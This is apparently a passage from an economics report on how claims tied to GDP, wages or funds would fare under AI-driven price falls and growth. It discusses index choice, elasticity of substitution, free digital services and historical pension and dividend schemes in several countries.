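Even a small AI sector can determine whether a payment is triggered. Suppose AI services sold to final buyers make up 1% of spending. Over a year, their price falls 90% and spending on them doubles, so the quantity sold is 20 times as large. The quantity of everything else rises 1%, while its prices and the population stay the same. Nominal GDP rises about 2%.

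| How statisticians measure the year | Real growth | Payment triggered by growth above 3% | Price-indexed $9,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 20.0% | pays | $7,650 |
| Fisher index | 11.1% | pays | $8,260 |
| New prices | 2.9% | nothing | $8,919 |
| Fisher index, AI price recorded as falling 25% | 2.5% | nothing | $8,960 |
| AI price recorded as unchanged | 2.0% | nothing | $9,000 |

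A 10% share that started at $9,000 pays $9,179 in every row. Whether the trigger is met depends entirely on which row the statistical office chooses, and officials could defend several of them. The fourth row is the most realistic because, according to Korinek and McKelvey, statistical agencies apply quality adjustments conservatively, and even in semiconductors a price fall of 20% to 30% a year counts as extreme. If an agency later made larger adjustments, measured growth could jump from 2.5% to 11.1% without any change in what people produced or bought.

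A Ukrainian-style formula, which pays more as growth rises, would be equally exposed. A government that owed money under such a formula would have a reason to prefer the cautious method and could truthfully call it standard practice.

Korinek and McKelvey warn that finance ministries will be unprepared if they cannot see AI's growth: "A windfall that cannot be seen cannot be shared." This is a good argument for better statistics and for estimating what a tax on AI would raise. It applies much less to a share of nominal GDP, which would pay out of whatever people spent on AI services even if nobody could agree on how much real output those services represented.

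### What official statisticians have changed

The System of National Accounts sets the international rules for GDP. The United Nations Statistical Commission unanimously approved a new version in March 2025, according to Klyuev and Tebrake of the IMF in *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy*. It replaces the 2008 version, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, is revising the European rules to match, according to EU Reporter.

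The published rules include a new chapter on digital products, UN DESA's *Digitalisation* (2025). In the United Nations draft of that chapter, AI systems are a special type of software, and countries should preferably report investment in them separately within the software total. The draft has less detail on AI that customers rent over the internet. After a respondent to the public consultation complained about this, the editors proposed adding "including artificial intelligence computing services" to the cloud computing section, according to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*.

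The draft has no separate method for deflating AI services. For cloud computing, it recommends following the prices of major products whose features stay fairly stable and adjusting for quality where necessary. This method suits AI models poorly because their features change within months. For computer chips, the draft accepts performance benchmarks as part of a hedonic adjustment, which gives some support to Korinek and McKelvey's approach.

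The way statisticians measure software that companies write for themselves could hide much of AI's effect. Because this software has no price, they usually estimate one from programmers' pay and other costs, and either assume that productivity is unchanged or borrow its growth rate from a related activity. If AI lets a team write ten times as much code for the same cost, statisticians who assume unchanged productivity will record no increase in output. The draft also excludes from investment the gradual improvement of AI systems that learn while in use, and it leaves the benefit households get from a wider choice of products out of the consumer deflator.

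Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis published three papers on AI between January 2025 and April 2026. The first explained that AI already enters GDP through categories such as software, research and semiconductors, according to New Space Economy's *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (2026). The later two used the existing accounts to look for AI's effects. Highfill and Samuels's *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* found that industries that used AI more intensively tended to charge lower prices, partly because labour and materials added less to their costs. This finding is a correlation across industries and does not provide a price index for AI itself.

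While the price of AI capability has fallen, the American consumer price index for computer software and accessories rose by a record 17% in the year to June 2026. *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026) reports this figure and links rising prices for technology products to demand created by AI investment. The two trends are compatible because they cover different products. But a public claim indexed to consumer prices would follow what households pay, including any increase caused by building data centres.

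### Why spending moves towards what AI leaves expensive

In the haircut example, cheap AI services attract so many buyers that total spending on them doubles. Often spending falls instead, because people have only so much use for a product, however cheap, and need other things alongside it. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much the mix of purchases changes when relative prices change. Spending shifts towards whatever becomes cheaper if the elasticity is above 1, and away from it if the elasticity is below 1.

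The elasticity in the original example is about 1.1. The table repeats the price fall with an elasticity of 0.5, keeping 50 haircuts at $1.

| | Elasticity of 1.1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI services sold (50 at the start) | 50,000 | 1,118 |
| AI services' part of all spending (50% at the start) | 67% | 4% |
| Real growth, chained over ten years | 56-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Haircuts that a 10% share can buy (10 at the start) | 15 | 5.2 |

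In the right-hand column, people use 22 times as many AI services, but real output less than doubles because they now spend almost all their money on haircuts. The share buys about half as many haircuts as before. If the central bank kept total spending at $150 instead of letting nominal GDP fall to $52, a haircut would cost $2.87 and the share would pay $15, so it would still buy 5.2 haircuts. A 10% share entitles its holder to a tenth of the haircuts and a tenth of the AI services, but the AI services can now be exchanged for very little.

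The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model of AI and growth around this mechanism. It extends William Baumol's idea that services such as haircuts become relatively expensive because barbers' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity is rising. In the model, even when nearly every task is automated, the few tasks that resist improvement can still limit growth.

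Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links. He notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the largest possible gain from automating part of the economy. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a fraction s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then

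new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an unlimited supply of free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Cognitive work that could be done from a computer might account for a third of GDP. Automating all of it perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, by half with 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level with 0.75. The elasticity matters more than how good the AI is. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of around 0.4 to 0.5 for the related elasticity between capital and labour.

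They then simulate the future with an elasticity of 0.3. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates much faster and income becomes infinite around 2060, which in practice means the model is no longer a useful guide. If 5% of tasks always need people, perfectly automating the rest raises output about 3.6-fold, and growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

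These simulations are preliminary. To estimate which tasks industries had automated and when, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. The historical pattern is still useful for judging AI. They calculate that if American business had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of its later productivity growth would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Under more cautious assumptions about the elasticity, the figure is 57%.

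Spending on AI more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025 as its price collapsed, so AI has not yet followed the right-hand column of the haircut table. This is consistent with the weak-links argument, because companies are still giving AI new tasks. Spending should shift away from AI only when AI improves at its existing tasks faster than it takes on new ones.

### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) think growth of 30% a year or more is about as likely as not by the end of the century. Their main argument is that companies can build AI workers, so population would no longer limit the number of workers. In standard growth models, output depends on ideas, machines and workers. Once investment can increase all three, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, the extra output can be invested in more inputs, and growth accelerates.

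Their argument depends only partly on new ideas. They estimate that computing hardware to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker. At that price, growth exceeds 30% a year in a model without technological progress if people invest more than about a fifth of output. The estimate relies on a very uncertain figure for how much computation the brain performs, and it assumes that AI software uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does.

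Weak links do not refute this argument, because it assumes AI that can replace people in nearly every task. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once machines take over the last tasks. The disagreement is mostly about how soon that happens. In the fastest scenario that Jones considers, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that at least 30% is more likely, because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Tom Davidson and colleagues have a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

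The weak-links side has stronger evidence about past technologies, but the other side has the better argument about AI and robots that can do everything people do. A government cannot know which side is right before it writes a claim, and the official growth rate may not show it afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by the output that statistical agencies measure, provided the agencies include new products and update their data often enough.

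The choice of index would matter least if AI and robots made everything cheaper at the same rate. If haircuts and AI services both became 500 times as plentiful, the old-price, new-price and Fisher indexes would all show 500-fold growth. The indexes differ most while AI transforms some products and barely affects others, which is also when people are most likely to ask a government whether the promised boom has arrived.

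## Output that has no market price

A share of nominal GDP needs no price index, but its value depends on people paying for things. If AI moves work from paid professionals to free or in-house software, GDP can fall even though people get the same services.

### What statisticians count without a sale

Most output enters GDP at the price somebody paid for it. Statisticians estimate a value for some output that nobody sells, and leave the rest out.

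| Activity | Treatment in GDP |
|---|---|
| Government services, such as state schools | Included at cost, mainly staff pay |
| Software that a company writes for its own use | Included as investment, at cost |
| Living in a home you own | Included at an estimated rent |
| Unpaid cooking, cleaning and child care | Left out |
| A free chatbot | Left out of household spending |

BEA estimates the value of unpaid housework, but its *Special Topics* page lists this as a separate account. Free digital services are a growing omission. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 400 million weekly users paid for its standard subscription in May 2025. The other 96% added nothing to recorded household spending on AI.

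### Tutors, lawyers and AI agents

Suppose a country has a million people and a GDP of $90 billion. Each of 100,000 families spends $3,000 a year on a tutor, then replaces the tutor with a $240 subscription from a domestic AI company. Spending on tutoring falls from $300 million to $24 million, which lowers GDP by $276 million, or 0.3%. A 10% share of GDP, divided equally, then pays each citizen $27.60 less a year. If the AI teaches as well as the tutors did, each family is $2,760 better off, while the tutors together lose $300 million a year in income until they find other work.

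GDP recovers if the families spend the money they save on other things produced in the country. It stays lower if they buy imports or choose to work less. If they use a free or foreign service instead of the domestic subscription, the initial fall is the full $300 million.

Legal work that a manufacturer buys from a law firm is an input, so its cost is part of the price of the manufacturer's machines. Suppose manufacturers replace $300 million of outside legal work with their own AI agents, which use $24 million of computing. If they keep their prices the same, GDP does not change. The law firms' contribution falls by $300 million, the computing company's rises by $24 million, and the manufacturers' rises by the remaining $276 million. Citizens entitled to 10% of GDP receive the same payment as before, although income has moved from lawyers to the manufacturers' owners. If competition forces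 the manufacturers to pass on the saving, GDP falls by $276 million until their customers spend the money they save.

A design agent might pay a testing agent in the same company with internal credits. These payments never enter GDP, however large they become. Payments between agents at different companies would be for inputs and would also cancel out in the total. The work affects GDP only when it changes what the company sells to final buyers or what it invests. Corrado (2025), in *Review of “Making AI Count”*, argues for statistics classified by business function, which could make in-house legal or design work easier to see.

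Government services behave more like the tutoring. Statisticians value them at cost, so if a tax office replaces $300 million of clerical work with $24 million of AI and answers just as many letters, recorded output falls by $276 million.

| Change | GDP at first | 10% share, per person | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families replace tutors | −$276 million | −$27.60 | The families |
| Companies replace outside lawyers and keep prices the same | No change | No change | The companies' owners |
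| Companies replace outside lawyers and cut prices | −$276 million | −$27.60 | Their customers |
| AI agents trade inside one company | No change | No change | Nobody, until sales or costs change |
| Government replaces clerks | −$276 million | −$27.60 | Taxpayers |

Coyle and Poquiz expect such cases to become common, and warn that measured output may fall while people become better off. They accept that output may eventually recover as the savings spread through the economy.

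### Software, data and models as investment

Spending on something a company will use for years counts as investment, which is part of GDP. When OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a new model, the cost can enter GDP as research and development. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI training and research used about $110 billion of computing in 2025, up from $45 billion in 2024.

Valuing in-house assets at cost creates the same problem as valuing government services at cost. The software American companies wrote for their own use was valued at $97.4 billion in 2024, according to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025). If AI halved the cost and companies wrote no more software, GDP would fall by about $49 billion, and a 10% share of GDP would pay each American about $14 less. Coyle and Poquiz see the same problem with films, adverts and songs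 that AI can generate at almost no cost.

Statisticians can also widen the production boundary. The 2025 international rules treat data that a company gathers for its own use as an asset, whereas countries previously treated the spending as a running expense. BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* reports that this change would have raised average American growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2024, or about 1.5% in total over the 22 years. A share claim would pay more after such a change, as it would after a rebasing, unless the law adjusted the percentage.

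GDP also does not account for how quickly these assets lose value. If a company spends $1 billion on a model that is obsolete a year later and then spends another $1 billion to replace it, GDP includes both sums in full. A share of GDP therefore includes some output that only replaces old chips and models.

### What AI added to GDP in 2025 and 2026

Imported chips enter the GDP calculation twice. Suppose an American company spends $4.5 million installing a large rack of AI chips, including $3 million for the imported server inside it. Statisticians add $4.5 million to investment and subtract $3 million for imports, leaving the $1.5 million of building, wiring and cooling work done in the United States. They subtract imports to remove the foreign output counted in investment, not because imports reduce American output.

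The costs in this example come from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), which puts the yearly rent on such a rack at $6.6 million to $10.1 million. Nearly all of that rent adds to American GDP if consumers or foreign companies pay it, but if an American car maker pays it, the rent is an input and adds nothing directly.

Estimates of AI's contribution differ widely, largely because economists disagree about which spending to include and whether to subtract imports.

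| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Part of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, Bank of Italy | First nine months of 2025 | Yes | About 20% |
| Federal Reserve staff | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | About 35% |
| James Knightley, ING | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 44% to 50% |

Furman's figure comes from Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*, which also quotes Goldman Sachs chief economist Jan Hatzius as saying that AI investment contributed "basically zero" in 2025. Knightley covers technology investment as a whole. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve staff estimate that AI spending added 0.73 points to growth of 2.1% in early 2026, even though net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points.

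None of these figures is an official measure of AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) explains that the US national accounts have no line for AI, so economists add up broad categories such as software and power facilities. These categories include ordinary office computers and power equipment for factories that have nothing to do with AI.

The estimates also mostly measure the cost of building AI, not what people get from using it. Carpinelli and colleagues expect services from the new data centres to add about as much to GDP as the investment has, because they assume final users buy a large part of those services. They have no data on how sales divide between final users and businesses, and Korinek and McKelvey think most AI output is an input for other businesses. If so, a share claim would rise during the construction boom and then gain much less directly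 from the finished data centres.

### What people would accept to give up Facebook

In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues try to include free services by measuring how much money people would need to go without them. They offered 2,885 American Facebook users a choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one of twelve amounts, from $1 to $1,000. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers promised to carry out the choice of one in every 200 and could check online whether that person stayed off Facebook.

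The median user wanted $42.17 for the month, or $506 for a year at the same rate. Multiplied by 202 million American users, that comes to $102 billion, about 0.5% of 2017 GDP. Including this value in GDP would have raised annual growth by 0.05 percentage points from 2003 to 2017. Another method, which estimates the price at which every user would have left, gives 0.11 points.

Researchers asked 213 students at a Dutch university for the lowest payment they would accept to lose their smartphone camera for a month, then drew a random price. If the price was higher than the student's figure, the student could receive it and have the camera sealed with tape. Naming a false figure could only hurt the student, who might miss a good offer or have to accept a bad one. The median figure was €68 a month, while the cameras in leading phones cost $20 to $35 to make. The researchers also tested WhatsApp,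 digital maps and five other services, and found that many of them added a lot of value.

They use cameras to show how GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions. If a new phone includes a camera and costs the same as the old one, people stop buying separate cameras. GDP falls by the amount they save, as it did in the tutoring example.

Economists have long doubted valuations based on hypothetical questions, because people don't have to act on their answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues met that objection for a single month by using real payments. For a whole year they had only hypothetical answers, which suggested about ten times the monthly figure instead of twelve. The student sample was unrepresentative, and the plausible range for the camera's value runs from €34 to €137. The draft paper also gives two figures for the camera's contribution to growth, 0.21 points a year in its calculation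 and about 0.63 in its abstract.

Some choices in the analysis affect the results more than sampling error does. The Facebook estimate of 0.11 points leaves out the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers, which the researchers considered too noisy. Including those answers raises the estimated total welfare gain by 2017 from $231 billion to $1,013 billion.

Adding up individual answers also does not show what the country would lose without Facebook, because each participant gave it up while their friends stayed. Someone might want $42 to leave alone and much less if everybody left together. This problem is smaller for an AI tutor, which is useful whether or not anyone else has one.

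Diane Coyle and John Poquiz list two alternatives to such experiments: valuing a free service at what it costs to provide, or at the price of its paid version. Suppose 200 million people use a free AI service that costs $30 per person per year to run. The paid version costs $240 a year, and the median user would want $500 to give up the free one for a year. The service is worth $6 billion a year based on its cost, $48 billion based on the paid version's price, and $100 billion based on the experiment.

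They also want statistical offices to collect more data on how people spend their time. If AI cuts an hour of form-filling to five minutes, a time-use survey could record the saving even when no money changes hands. They note that existing accounts value housework at what a paid worker would charge, which will make less sense once machines do much of it.

### Could welfare set the payment?

A law could promise citizens 10% of GDP-B instead of 10% of GDP, but the government would still have to pay in money. It cannot collect a tenth of the benefit people get from a free chatbot. It could tax the provider's advertising sales or computing, but those already have prices.

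In the earlier budget example, GDP fell from 100 to 80, which left 24 in tax revenue and cut the cost of a 10% share to 8. If the fall occurred because free AI services replaced paid ones, and people valued the free services at 40, the wider measure would be 120. A 10% share of it would cost 12, or half of revenue.

Under the wider measure, the government would also send people cash because the free services they already receive are valuable. People who do not use those services would have a better case for extra money.

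A payment to hundreds of millions of people would depend on a few thousand survey answers. The 95% confidence interval for Facebook's value is $79 billion to $132 billion a year, so sampling error alone could change the cost of a 10% claim by $5 billion. Participants who knew that the payment depended on their answers would have a reason to exaggerate, and a government would have a reason to survey less popular services.

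Brynjolfsson and colleagues intend GDP-B as a companion to GDP and suggest that statistical offices could publish it in a separate account or adopt the method in official GDP. A separate account would help a legislature review the percentage in a share claim. If the payment has fallen, the account could help show whether recipients have become poorer or now get more for free, but it is too imprecise to set the payment.

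### When a smaller base should worry claimants

Suppose AI makes many services so cheap that GDP per person falls by 5%, from $90,000 to $85,500. A claim on 10% of GDP then pays each resident $450 less. If the whole fall comes from residents paying lower prices, they save an average of $4,500 each, ten times what they lose from the claim.

Some people can have large losses that the average does not show. A parent who used to pay for tutoring may save thousands of dollars. A pensioner who spends almost everything on rent, food and help with washing may save nothing and still lose the $450. A tutor who cannot find other work loses a salary as well as part of the claim. Claimants should therefore compare the fall in their payment with the fall in their own bills.

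GDP can fall because companies replace local staff with AI from abroad, as in the earlier example of the $30 subscription. If those companies keep their prices the same, residents may save nothing, and the falling base is then a much worse sign than when families stop paying for tutors.

Cheap services can also strain the budget, because tax revenue falls by more than the cost of the claim. If taxes take 30% of GDP, the 5% fall leaves the government $900 per person short, unless AI also makes public services cheaper to run.

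GDP can also recover in a way that leaves some citizens worse off. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI prices to fall more slowly, or even rise, once buyers compare AI with the cost of hiring a person instead of with last year's model. If the tutoring subscription rose from $240 to $2,000, GDP in the million-person country would rise by $176 million and the share would pay each citizen $17.60 more, but each family with a subscription would pay $1,760 more for the same lessons.

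## How pensions and public dividends tied to wages, GDP or a fund have fared

Governments have used most of these payment rules for years to pay pensions and dividends, in some cases to tens of millions of people. In almost every scheme, politicians later changed the rule or softened its effects, to save money or to protect recipients.

### A fixed sum in Iran

In December 2010, Iran's government cut its energy subsidies and raised official energy prices to between 1.6 and 9 times their old level. In return, it paid about 75 million people, almost the whole population, each a fixed 455,000 rials a month. The payment was worth about $45 at the official exchange rate, or 28% of the median household's income per person. Enami and Lustig, in *Inflation and the Erosion of the Poverty Reduction Impact*, estimate that the switch from subsidies to cash cut the poverty rate from 22.5% to 10.6% in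 the short run.

Iran's payment was not linked to prices. About a year after it began, when inflation was already above 10%, Iran Times' *Welfare benefit won't be upped for inflation* reported that the government would not raise it. Dawn later reported a plan to pay 730,000 rials, but in 2016 recipients were still getting about 450,000, by then worth $13.

In a summary for the Economic Research Forum, Enami and Lustig report that prices rose 136.5% over five years and that the payment lost nearly half its value. But a price rise of that size cuts the value of a fixed sum by 58%. If household incomes only kept up with prices, the payment fell from 28% of median income to about 12%, without the government repealing or amending anything.

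### Indexing to prices instead of wages

In 1979 Britain's basic state pension was worth 26% of average full-time earnings. Margaret Thatcher's government ended the link to earnings in 1980 and raised the pension with prices instead, and later Labour governments kept that policy. By 2008 the pension had fallen below 16% of earnings (Cribb, Emmerson and Karjalainen, 2023, *The triple lock*, Institute for Fiscal Studies).

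Pensioners could still buy what they had bought before, but a pension that had kept its 1979 ratio to earnings would have been more than 60% larger. Real wage growth of only about 1.7% a year was enough to produce that gap. At 10% a year, the same gap would open in five years.

US Social Security ties a retiree's first benefit to wages by adjusting past earnings for the growth of average pay, then raises the benefit with prices. The replacement rate, which is the benefit as a percentage of earnings before retirement, has been fairly stable from one birth cohort to the next since the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*. A stable rate means that first benefits buy more for each new cohort, and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefits and Price Indexing* notes that this adds to the program's costs.

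One proposal to cut those costs would tie first benefits to prices as well, starting with people who become eligible in 2032. The program's trustees expect wages to outgrow prices by about 1.1% a year in the long run. The table shows how price indexing would change a 40% replacement rate if wages outgrew prices at that pace or at two faster ones.

| Years after the switch | Real wages grow 1.1% a year | Real wages grow 3% a year | Real wages grow 10% a year |
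|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 36% | 30% | 15% |
| 30 | 29% | 16% | 2% |
| 50 | 23% | 9% | 0.3% |

The official cost estimates point to a decline of similar size. Under current law, the program will fall short by 4.84% of taxable pay in the 75th year of the projection. Price indexing would improve that year's balance by 7.67 points, creating a surplus, according to the Social Security Administration's *Summary Measures and Graphs* (2025). Revenue was 12.8% of taxable pay in 2025, according to the agency's *Detailed Single Year Tables*. If it stayed near that level, benefits would cost roughly 17.6% of taxable pay under current law and 10% with price indexing, so total pensions would be more than two fifths smaller relative to earnings.

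Initial Social Security benefits have been indexed to wages since the late 1970s, and Congress has not switched them to price indexing. During a funding crisis in 1983, Congress delayed that year's cost-of-living increase by six months and voted to gradually raise the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. The higher age lowers the monthly benefit of anyone who retires at 65, although the indexing formula has not changed.

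Existing retirees would gain nothing from an AI boom under the American rule. Suppose a worker retires on $24,000 a year, and real wages then grow by 7% a year for a decade. At the end of the decade, the pension still buys what $24,000 bought at the start, while a worker with an equivalent career who retires then gets about $47,000 a year after adjusting for inflation.

### Taking the highest of three rates

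According to Cribb and colleagues, Britain reversed the long decline in its state pension relative to earnings mainly by introducing a new state pension for people who reached pension age from April 2016. The triple lock helped to a lesser extent. Since 2011 it has raised the pension each April by the highest of consumer price inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%. The Pensions Policy Institute (2024) says the triple lock's designers intended it to ratchet the pension upwards. The law requires only that the pension keep up with earnings, so the other two parts are a political promise.

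The UK's triple lock raises the state pension each year by the highest of three rates, which makes the pension grow faster than any one of them. Between 2010 and 2023, prices rose 42%, earnings rose 40% and the pension rose 60%, according to Cribb and colleagues. Professional Adviser's *Triple lock has lifted state pension 14% above earnings-only level* (2026) reports an estimate that the gap with earnings was about the same three years later.

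The ratchet's effect depends on how volatile the economy is as well as how fast it grows. If earnings alternately rose 15% and fell 10% for ten years, with inflation always below 2.5%, earnings would end up 19% higher, but the pension would be 2.3 times its starting level. A series of booms and slumps caused by AI could make such a promise unaffordable even if average growth were ordinary.

The government suspended the rule once, after the pandemic. The earnings figure for April 2021 was −1.0%, so the pension rose by the 2.5% minimum. The next year's figure was 8.6%, because furloughed workers had returned to normal pay. Applying the rule would have raised the pension by 11.3% over the two years, while earnings rose 7.5%. Ministers dropped the earnings part for a year, as the BBC's *Triple lock pension pledge suspended for one year* reported, and pensioners got 3.1%.

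Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, expects the triple lock to cost £15.5 billion a year by 2029–30, three times the initial estimate, according to Pensions Age's *OBR figures prompt calls for govt to review state pension uprating*. Actuarial Post reports that the forecaster now projects that state pension spending will rise from 5% of GDP to about 9% by 2075–76, compared with about 7% if the pension rose only in line with earnings.

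In September 2026 the government announced that it would change the rule from April 2030. The pension will still rise each year by at least inflation or 2.5%, but it will rise by more only if it would otherwise fall below its 2029–30 ratio to average earnings. In 2022 such a rule would have raised the pension by 4.9%, just enough to catch up with earnings growth over the two years. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham sets out plans* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) estimates that the change will save £15 billion a year by the end of the 2030s and £50 billion by 2050, which the government has promised to a care service for older people. The government had not yet introduced the legislation by late October, according to Full Fact's *Has the government legislated to 'adjust' the state pension triple lock?* (2026).

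Pensioners keep the gains the triple lock has already given them. In *The Future of the Triple Lock*, Bell (2026), who briefed journalists on the plan, expects the pension to reach a record of just over 30% of earnings before the change. But Bell argues that earlier governments in practice paid for the triple lock by raising the pension age, which hit people on the lowest incomes hardest. Cribb and colleagues had warned in 2023 that an expensive formula could lead to this.

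Most working-age benefits rise under a less generous rule than the state pension. In April 2027 they will rise 3.5%, in line with prices, while the state pension will rise 3.9%, in line with earnings (McFadden 2026, *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*). A payment for people who lose work to AI would be closer to a working-age benefit than to a pension.

### Accounts and pensions that could shrink

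Sweden and Italy built pensions that could fall as well as rise. Both use notional accounts, in which the state records each worker's contributions while spending the money on today's pensions. It adds interest to the accounts each year and converts each balance into a pension at retirement. Barr and Diamond (2011), in *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism*, describe these accounts as one of two recent innovations in public pensions, along with automatic adjustments that keep a system solvent when the economy weakens.

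Swedish workers earn a pension credit of 16% of their pay, up to a ceiling, according to the country's pensions agency, Pensionsmyndigheten. Their accounts grow with average income. Pensions in payment also follow average income, minus 1.6% a year, because the first payment already assumes that much growth. If the system's liabilities exceed its assets, the agency multiplies the income index by the ratio of assets to liabilities, an adjustment known as the brake. Settergren, who was responsible for developing the brake, wrote that a system which stays solvent with a fixed contribution rate "inevitably entails a risk that the value of pensions will vary".

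The brake first applied in 2010, after the financial crisis had cut the value of the system's reserve funds. Average income had risen by 0.3% and the ratio was 0.9826, so pensions changed by

(1.003 × 0.9826) ÷ 1.016 = 0.970

Sweden's pension cut was 3.0%. It would have been about 4.5% if politicians had kept the original method, which valued the reserve funds at the end of the year. They switched to a three-year average, which spread the cut over a longer period. The Center for Retirement Research's *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis* concluded that political considerations may affect even automatic adjustments.

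Over 2010 and 2011, Swedish pensions fell by just over 7% while wages rose about 5%. The brake acts on old data, much as Ukraine's warrants did, so pensioners took the loss from 2008 after the economy had started to recover. The government made up part of the loss by raising pensioners' tax allowance in both years, at general taxpayers' expense. Pensioners' organisations still objected that workers had received larger tax cuts. The pension system's own rule stayed in force and cut pensions again in 2014. When the system's finances improved, pensions rose faster than usual until they caught up with the income index in 2018.

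The Swedish index follows average income, but the system's revenue follows total pay, which can grow much more slowly than average income if AI puts people out of work, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. In that scenario, Swedish pensions would first rise with the average wage. The brake would then reverse most of the increase, in the middle of a boom, unless rising share prices had added enough to the reserve funds to cover the difference.

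Italy credits its pension accounts with the average growth of nominal GDP over five years, which makes it the largest working example of a public claim that follows output. After the recessions that followed the financial crisis, that average turned negative for the first time, at −0.19% for 2014, which would have cut a €100,000 account by about €190. In 2015 the government issued Decree Law 65, which bars the credited rate from falling below zero. The law lets the state recover the difference from later positive rates, but parliament waived this for the 2014 loss.

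The same decree dealt with a much larger dispute about pensions already being paid. In late 2011, during the euro crisis, the government had suspended inflation-linked increases for 2012 and 2013 on pensions above three times the minimum. Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office (2015) estimated that this affected about 30% of pensions. The Italian Constitutional Court (2015) struck down the suspension, and the decree then repaid only part of the money, with none going to pensioners with the largest pensions.

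Italian pension accounts grow in line with GDP, but contributions are 33% of pay. Suppose nominal GDP doubles in a decade while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. The accounts would roughly double, but contributions would rise by only half. The state would have to cover the gap with other taxes, cut the benefit paid on each account, or break the link to GDP. Italy has not yet faced this choice, because its problem so far has been slow growth.

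### Alaska's dividend

Alaska saves part of its oil revenue in the Permanent Fund, a state-owned investment fund, and has paid residents an annual dividend from its earnings since 1982. The legal formula takes 21% of the fund's total net income over five years and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, 600,000 eligible residents would each get $3,500. Averaging over five years reduces the effect of a bad stock market year on the dividend.

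Alaska followed the formula for more than three decades. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. Ray's expectation that citizens would defend a universal payment held until oil prices collapsed and left a large hole in the state budget. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the dividend money, and each resident received $1,022 instead of more than $2,000.

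A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the full transfer. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, and the court held that the amendment that created the fund did not exempt the dividend from this rule. The legislature therefore has to approve the money each year, and the governor can veto it, but neither has to follow the formula, which is still on the books.

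In 2018 the legislature allowed the state to draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year for the general budget, which also pays for the dividend. Since then the dividend has depended on annual bargaining. It was $992 in 2020 and $3,284 in 2022, when high oil prices had raised state revenue. In 2026 the legislature set it at $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and prices have more than tripled since.

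Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund returned 12.4% in its latest year and reached $91.9 billion. The $3.8 billion it sent made up about two thirds of the revenue the state can spend freely, while the 2026 dividends cost only about $720 million. Spending on schools and police now competes with the dividend for the same money, which it did not do when oil taxes paid for most of the budget.

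Everyone receives the same dividend, so a $1,000 cut takes a far larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich family's. *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026) argues from this that the state should stop using the dividend to balance its budget. The article is advocacy, but the unequal burden is a matter of arithmetic. Alaska has no personal income tax, and cutting the dividend spares residents a new tax, which benefits high earners most.

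### Who changed the rules, and for whom

| Rule | What happened | Who acted | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, fixed sum | Inflation cut its value by more than half in five years | Nobody needed to | Payers |
| Britain, pension linked to earnings | Prices replaced earnings in 1980 | Parliament | Payers |
| Britain, triple lock | One-year suspension in 2022; change planned for 2030 | Ministers and Parliament | Payers |
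| United States, first benefits linked to wages | In force since the late 1970s, with a higher pension age | Congress | Payers, from the higher age |
| Italy, accounts linked to GDP | Floor of zero after a negative rate | Government and parliament | Recipients |
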